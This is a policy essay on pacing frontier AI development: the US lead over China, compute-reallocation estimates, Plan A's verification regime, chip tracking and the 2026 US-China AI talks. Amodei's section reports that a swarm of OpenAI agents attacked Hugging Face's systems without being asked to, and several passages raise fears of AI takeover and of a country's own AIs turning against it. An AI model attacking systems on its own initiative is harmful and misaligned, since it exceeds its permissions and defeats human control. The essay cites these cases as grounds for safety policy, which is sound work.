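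Krishnan doesn't measure the drag at Facebook, and he grants that the company presumably thinks its lawyers are worth it. But his objection shows that the effect on the lead depends heavily on whether the rules raise costs or slow research. Suppose the rules added 20% to the cost of training, ten times Alexander's estimate. The compute lead would fall only from 10 to about 8.3. If the rules instead made research 20% slower, the United States would lose 2.4 months of its lead every year, which is most of the lead Raschka measured.

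Alexander's estimate also has little bearing on a pause. He left it out because most of its supporters want China to join, and he accepted that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially.

### Amodei's proposal and the refusals

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he now wanted a slower pace. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because, without being asked to, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

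He made three requests, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company should give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. They would need government help, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
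3. Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as each side can check compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He says that this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

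He also says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. That claim depends on holding China back by other means, because the second step on its own would slow the democracies and leave China free to continue, so he also wanted limits on chip sales to China. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 include a similar plan, in which the United States tightens export controls, stops Chinese labs from distilling American models and speeds up the use of AI in democracies.

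Altman and Musk supported Amodei, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in everyone slowing down together. This is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, but it doesn't show whether limits would make the United States lose its lead.

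President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both refused to support a slowdown, citing China. Trump made his case in a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with him.

The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a lost lead in AI may be impossible to recover. When the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, America could build more. But better AI builds better AI, so a country that falls behind may keep falling further behind.

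Thiessen attacked a "nuclear-style freeze", which Amodei had not proposed. Brose's argument is more serious, but it applies only to a slowdown large enough to let China overtake the United States. It also assumes that AI will soon start improving itself rapidly, which is what alarms Amodei. If that happens, losing control of AI also becomes more likely, whichever country is ahead.

### Can the United States afford it?

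Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an attempt to work out how much room the United States has to slow down. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers only national security. Under his version of pacing, labs might cap the compute they use for research but would still deploy AI as widely as they like.

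He first suggests that pacing might not slow progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided them. This is possible, but the evidence comes from one company in one bad year. He also argues that a lead China can steal or copy overnight isn't worth much, and that slower progress would give American labs time to improve their security.

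The main argument that the United States could slow down without losing its lead is about compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, because some work has to wait for other work to finish. He thinks that when the two labs' models are equally good, 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed, which is roughly the square root. On these estimates, an American lab could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its research compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

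Deployment would favour America even more. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9, and each spends 0.5 on research. America would have 8.5 left to run AI systems in the economy and the armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5. This assumes a single American research effort. If three American labs each spent 0.5, the ratio would be 15.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan. Labs would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check the disclosures, and labs would then move compute away from capabilities research. In one example, a lab cuts that research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want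 governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

The table combines their shares with Parrack's estimate. It assumes that research speed follows the square-root rule and that the Chinese lab keeps spending 64% of its compute on capabilities. The last column shows what would happen if America's national advantage fell from nine to two and the gap between the leading labs shrank in proportion. Years of unrestricted chip sales might reduce the national advantage that much.

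| American lab's share of compute spent on capabilities | Research speed relative to Chinese lab, US ahead 9 to 1 | The same, US ahead 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 19% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With the present advantage, the cut to 19% would leave the lead roughly unchanged, and the 15% cap would shorten it by about a month each year. With an advantage of two to one, the American lab would be slightly slower than its rival even without pacing, and under either limit it would lose six months or more each year. Judging by these rough numbers, chip sales to China could damage the lead more than fairly severe pacing would.

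Parrack himself considers the possibilities that export controls fail and that China pools its compute while America can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a strong case for the pooling scenario. China only needs to give one lab enough chips, not match America's national total, and it appeared to have enough to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips. If China pooled everything and America's compute were split evenly among four labs, each American lab would have 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project. Cutting to 19% would then make an American lab about a fifth slower than its Chinese rival. CSIS adds that a single frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030, which would make pooling less effective.

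The third danger Parrack considers is that America loses its lead by accident. Brose's argument is strongest here. Parrack's estimate of research speed assumes that the two labs have equally good models, but a Chinese lab with better AI researchers might get more from fewer chips.

These estimates may all overstate how much of its lead the United States would lose by pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a purely American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Krishnan thought in 2025 that theft contributed little to that progress. If he was right, the effect would be small, and better security would also do less to protect the lead.

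### What the lead is worth to Cowen

Amodei and Cowen both want America to stay ahead of China. In his 2023 essay, Cowen says that waiting passes the problem to the Chinese, whereas Amodei thinks America can slow down and stay ahead as long as China can't buy the chips to catch up. Cowen has less faith in export controls, which he expects to lose value over time, and he thinks big leads are hard to keep. But if the lead will shrink whatever America does, there is less reason to save it for later, and America could slow down more now than in five years without falling behind.

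Cowen's forecasts also suggest that the lead is less valuable than he implied when he called it "critically important" in his essay. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, as he expects, the economy will be about 5% larger after ten years than without AI. If a pause delayed that growth by a year, the economy would end up about half a percent smaller than without the pause. That is a lot of money, but hardly enough to decide who dominates the world. And if Chinese models already have a Western character, as he says, it would also matter less culturally if China were ahead.

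Others have asked what a lead would achieve. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Krishnan thinks the answer depends on what AI turns out to be. If it remains an ordinary technology, a country that loses the race ends up like Europe, which he considers "not that bad". If it becomes something like a god, the loss is permanent. Cowen's growth forecast and his "messy slog" fit the first case.

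The best answer on Cowen's behalf is that growth is a poor measure of power. The atom bomb changed the balance of power between countries without doing much for their economies. Hospitals, schools and regulators are slow to change, so AI could add only half a percentage point to growth even if armies and intelligence agencies adopt it much faster. Cowen's modest forecast also weakens the case for a pause, because AI that remains as dependent on people as he expects is less likely to escape human control. Amodei expects far more from AI than Cowen does, including cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, which is partly why he fears it more.

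That answer preserves most of Cowen's case against stopping. It gives less support to his claim about the lead, because he doesn't believe in a decisive advantage and doubts that America would make much use of one. His remaining concern is that America shouldn't fall behind, in case China uses AI for military or political pressure. By Parrack's figures, America could slow its research to China's speed without falling behind.

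Cowen could reply that governments can't control a slowdown precisely enough to use up only part of the lead. In his 2023 column, he expected politicians to extend a pause that had no agreed test for ending it. Estimates of the lead range from three months to a year, so a government could easily use up all of it before anyone noticed.

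## Can the United States and China agree to slow down?

All of those estimates assume that America slows down while China carries on. Most people who want a pause say they want both countries to stop, and they complain that their critics ignore this. Alexander made this complaint in a 2026 comic dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter proposes a pause that both countries can verify and an opponent answers every time that China will win if America stops alone. Alexander cites PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, which asks "primarily" for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. He also quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

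Alexander's supporter says that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause." This is true of the advocates Alexander quotes, but slightly too strong as a general claim. Geoffrey Irving wants every lab to stop whatever the others do, and the 2023 open letter offered no way to bring China in.

Some people inside the industry have taken a similar position. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, said it would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did. A month later, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked Washington to support pacing internationally. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know because China might not pause too, which is the usual reason for hesitating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on checking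 compliance, quotes his answer.

The United States loses little if China rejects a conditional offer to slow down. In the worked example earlier, a slowdown sometimes needed a very high chance of success because failure let China build first. If America keeps working until both countries are ready to stop, a refusal leaves it roughly where it would have been anyway, so even a small chance of acceptance makes the offer worthwhile. America would lose more if China signed an agreement and then secretly broke it, so much depends on whether each side could catch the other cheating.

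### How Plan A would work

One of the most detailed proposals is *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. The plan is a story in which the American government makes good decisions every year until 2040 and other governments follow their own interests. Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States proposes joint regulation when it sees that it can't control an approaching intelligence explosion. China accepts because it has similar fears and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

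The agreement limits how capable AI models may become. Both countries raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. Existing companies still train and sell models, but only in licensed data centres. Each government regulates its own companies and checks on the other's, in three ways:

1. **New chips.** Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and they are all in the United States, China or countries over which one of the two has a strong hold. The two governments order them to supply licensed customers only, and send inspectors to make sure.
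2. **Existing chips.** Investigators find most of them by looking for enormous data centres, and trace the rest through sales records. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5%.
3. **What the chips are doing.** The chips move to licensed sites, where the other country's auditors install monitoring devices and check that nobody has tampered with them.

The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo. He also wants labs to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private.

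Plan A assumes that both sides will try to cheat. It calculates that if China hid the missing 1.5% of chips and used them to train a military AI, China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, the licensed projects would have far more compute and keep advancing.

Kokotajlo worries more about an open breakdown, because the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. He therefore wants each country to be able to destroy any data centres the other has built since signing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two methods. One is a kill switch that the rival controls. The other is to put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk of starting a world war. Congress seems very unlikely to pay for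 data centres on those terms.

The ceiling rises quickly in the early 2030s and stops in the middle of the decade, at about the level of the best human experts. AIs at that level then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander wants to finish within a decade or two because the treaty might collapse, a hidden project would have time to catch up, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let almost anyone train a dangerous model.

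Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. That forecast depends on what both governments choose, so the chance that China would accept a serious American offer could be a good deal higher. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan goes ahead.

### What inspectors could check

A complete shutdown would be the easiest agreement to verify, because inspectors could cut the power to data centres and check that it stays off. But most pause advocates want people to be able to keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training without seeing trade or military secrets. The equipment for that is not ready, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that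 governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and could check some simpler agreements with existing hardware.

Tracking new chips looks feasible now. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that three firms make the memory. Inspectors would need ways to confirm the location of chips that have already left the factory. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), video inspection of data centres is relatively well established. Two other methods would be new to export enforcement, though they rely on existing technology. One estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. The other requires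 the owner to send some chips back at short notice.

Finding chips deliberately left off the list is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. They assume in the comparison below that nobody is disguising the site.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What it looks like from outside | Can outsiders find it? |
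|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building this small | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Hardly ever |

The evidence that satellite images can reveal hidden data centres is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one test, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government hiding a site would make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. That upper end is close to the 100,000 chips used in a leading American training run, though frontier models may need far more by 2030.

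Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, though it identified the buildings for only 15% of them. They think about a million chips, or 5%, would still be unaccounted for after further work. Plan A's figure of 98.5% would leave about 300,000. Governments with inspectors and full sales records ought to do better than researchers with public sources, but nobody has shown that they could account for 98.5%. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's team admits to "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

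### Would an agreement last?

Arms control is a better comparison for an AI agreement than Cowen's examples of the World Trade Organization, the United Nations and the war in Ukraine. The first two need many countries to agree on many subjects, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit particular weapons while remaining enemies.

The record of arms control is mixed. Alexander says that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Cowen was partly right about Ukraine, because the conflict there damaged an agreement between nuclear rivals. These cases suggest that a deal is possible, but that nobody should expect it to be permanent.

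Kokotajlo suggests that AI might be easier to limit than nuclear weapons because he thinks a country's own AI systems might attack it, which its warheads are very unlikely to do. A government that believed him would have a selfish reason to slow down. He prefers to compare Plan A with the alliance against Germany in the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. Cowen has drawn the same comparison. The example is less reassuring than either of them makes it sound, because the allies had a common enemy who was already attacking, and they fell out soon after they won.

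Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties was more specific than Cowen's: a country that cheated on an AI agreement could overtake everyone else. Plan A answers this fairly well while the ceiling is rising, because a small secret project has to advance faster than much larger legal ones. The answer is weaker once the ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, because the secret project can then catch up to the legal ones.

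China also already has a large stock of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. If China declared none of these, it would start with far more than 1.5% of its chips outside the agreement. Many of them are presumably in ordinary data centres that inspectors could find, and an amnesty might persuade China to declare them. They will also matter less over time. If the world's stock keeps doubling every nine months, the share made up by these 660,000 will fall from about 3% to about 0.2% in three years.

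Research is harder to police than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, and that running an existing model to help with research takes relatively few chips. In the discussion of Plan A, one critic argued that someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on publishing such work. Defenders answered that the plan already includes efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that censoring researchers would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. But if labs have to publish nearly everything about how they train models, people working on a hidden project can read it too, a risk Kokotajlo's plan accepts for the sake of transparency.

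### Would China catch up during a pause?

A sceptic could object to an agreement even if verification were perfect. China is behind in chips and chip-making, but if training stops for ten years while China keeps building chip factories, the United States may have lost its lead in compute by the time the agreement ends.

The advocates mostly concede this. Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They admit that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that its inspections could leak sensitive information, but they think racing is worse. Kokotajlo goes further and wants other countries to catch up, because he fears what a few companies or one president could do with a monopoly.

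An agreement could restrict chip-making as well as training. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two, including the treaty by Scher and colleagues, cap chip production. Plan A relies more on the ability to destroy new data centres. But engineers in both countries would keep what they had learned in the meantime, so if the agreement failed, America would probably resume the race with a smaller lead. Whether that is acceptable depends on how valuable the lead is and how dangerous it would be to go on without an agreement, which Cowen and his critics disagreed about from the start.

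People who want both to pace AI development at home and to reach an agreement with China face a difficulty. Amodei would protect the American lead by denying China chips, but China has little reason to sign an agreement unless the terms offer it something better than permanent second place.

### Trust and enforcement

Experts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, have described the distrust between America and China. Inspections exist for countries that distrust each other, so distrust doesn't by itself make an agreement impossible. Distrust matters more when an inspector asks to enter a data centre that also does military work. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse that problem, or examine how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement and what either would do after catching a violation.

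In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett warns about the powers governments would need to enforce an indefinite pause. He observes that people concerned about AI risk rarely demanded strict and immediate regulation before 2022, but that such demands then became common. He expects them to grow as AI improves, perhaps into a call for an indefinite pause.

Alexander's reply, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares chips with controlled medicines. Drug factories register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record every sale in a database. Few people think these rules make them live under tyranny, and a month's supply of the sedative Xanax still costs $14.

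The comparison works while dangerous AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which ordinary people don't own. It becomes weaker as fewer chips are needed. Scher and colleagues already propose monitoring clusters of more than 16 H100s, which are far too small for satellites to find. If better algorithms one day make home computers powerful enough for dangerous AI, enforcement would begin to look like what Barnett fears. Alexander wants Plan A to end within a decade or two, which suggests that he sees the problem. Barnett's warning is therefore a much stronger objection to an indefinite pause than to Plan A, provided that Plan A does end.

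### What the two governments have done

Trump and Xi met in China in May 2026, discussed AI, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on it, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. They signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

They got a little further in September, when Xi visited Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the new dialogue would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The announcements are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence",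 Trump's preferred name for AI. The channel could help if another swarm of agents got loose and attacked computers across a border, but it doesn't restrict what anyone builds. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found "no major breakthroughs" at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the agreement in similarly vague terms. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump,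 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That would limit how armies use AI but leave companies free to make it more capable.

BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over chips as unresolved.

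Many Chinese commentators see the chip restrictions and the talk of safety as one policy. Experts in Global Times read American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

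This suspicion is understandable, since Amodei asked for a slower pace and for limits on chip sales in the same essay. But China also bargains through its state media, so their hostility to an American plan is weak evidence of what Xi would accept. Krueger thinks China has shown more interest than America in slowing down and regulating.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the new dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Either approach would give the two governments a starting point for an agreement if an accident frightened them both.

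Cowen's 2023 claim that cooperation was unavailable was too sweeping, because the two governments now hold talks on AI risk and have agreed to tell each other about incidents. The claim still holds for the kind of cooperation that a mutual pause needs, since no agreement between them limits AI development, requires chips to be counted or lets inspectors into data centres. China's refusal could explain this, but so could American opposition. Trump himself opposes a slowdown, giving China as his reason, and there is no sign that he has offered Xi a mutual limit.
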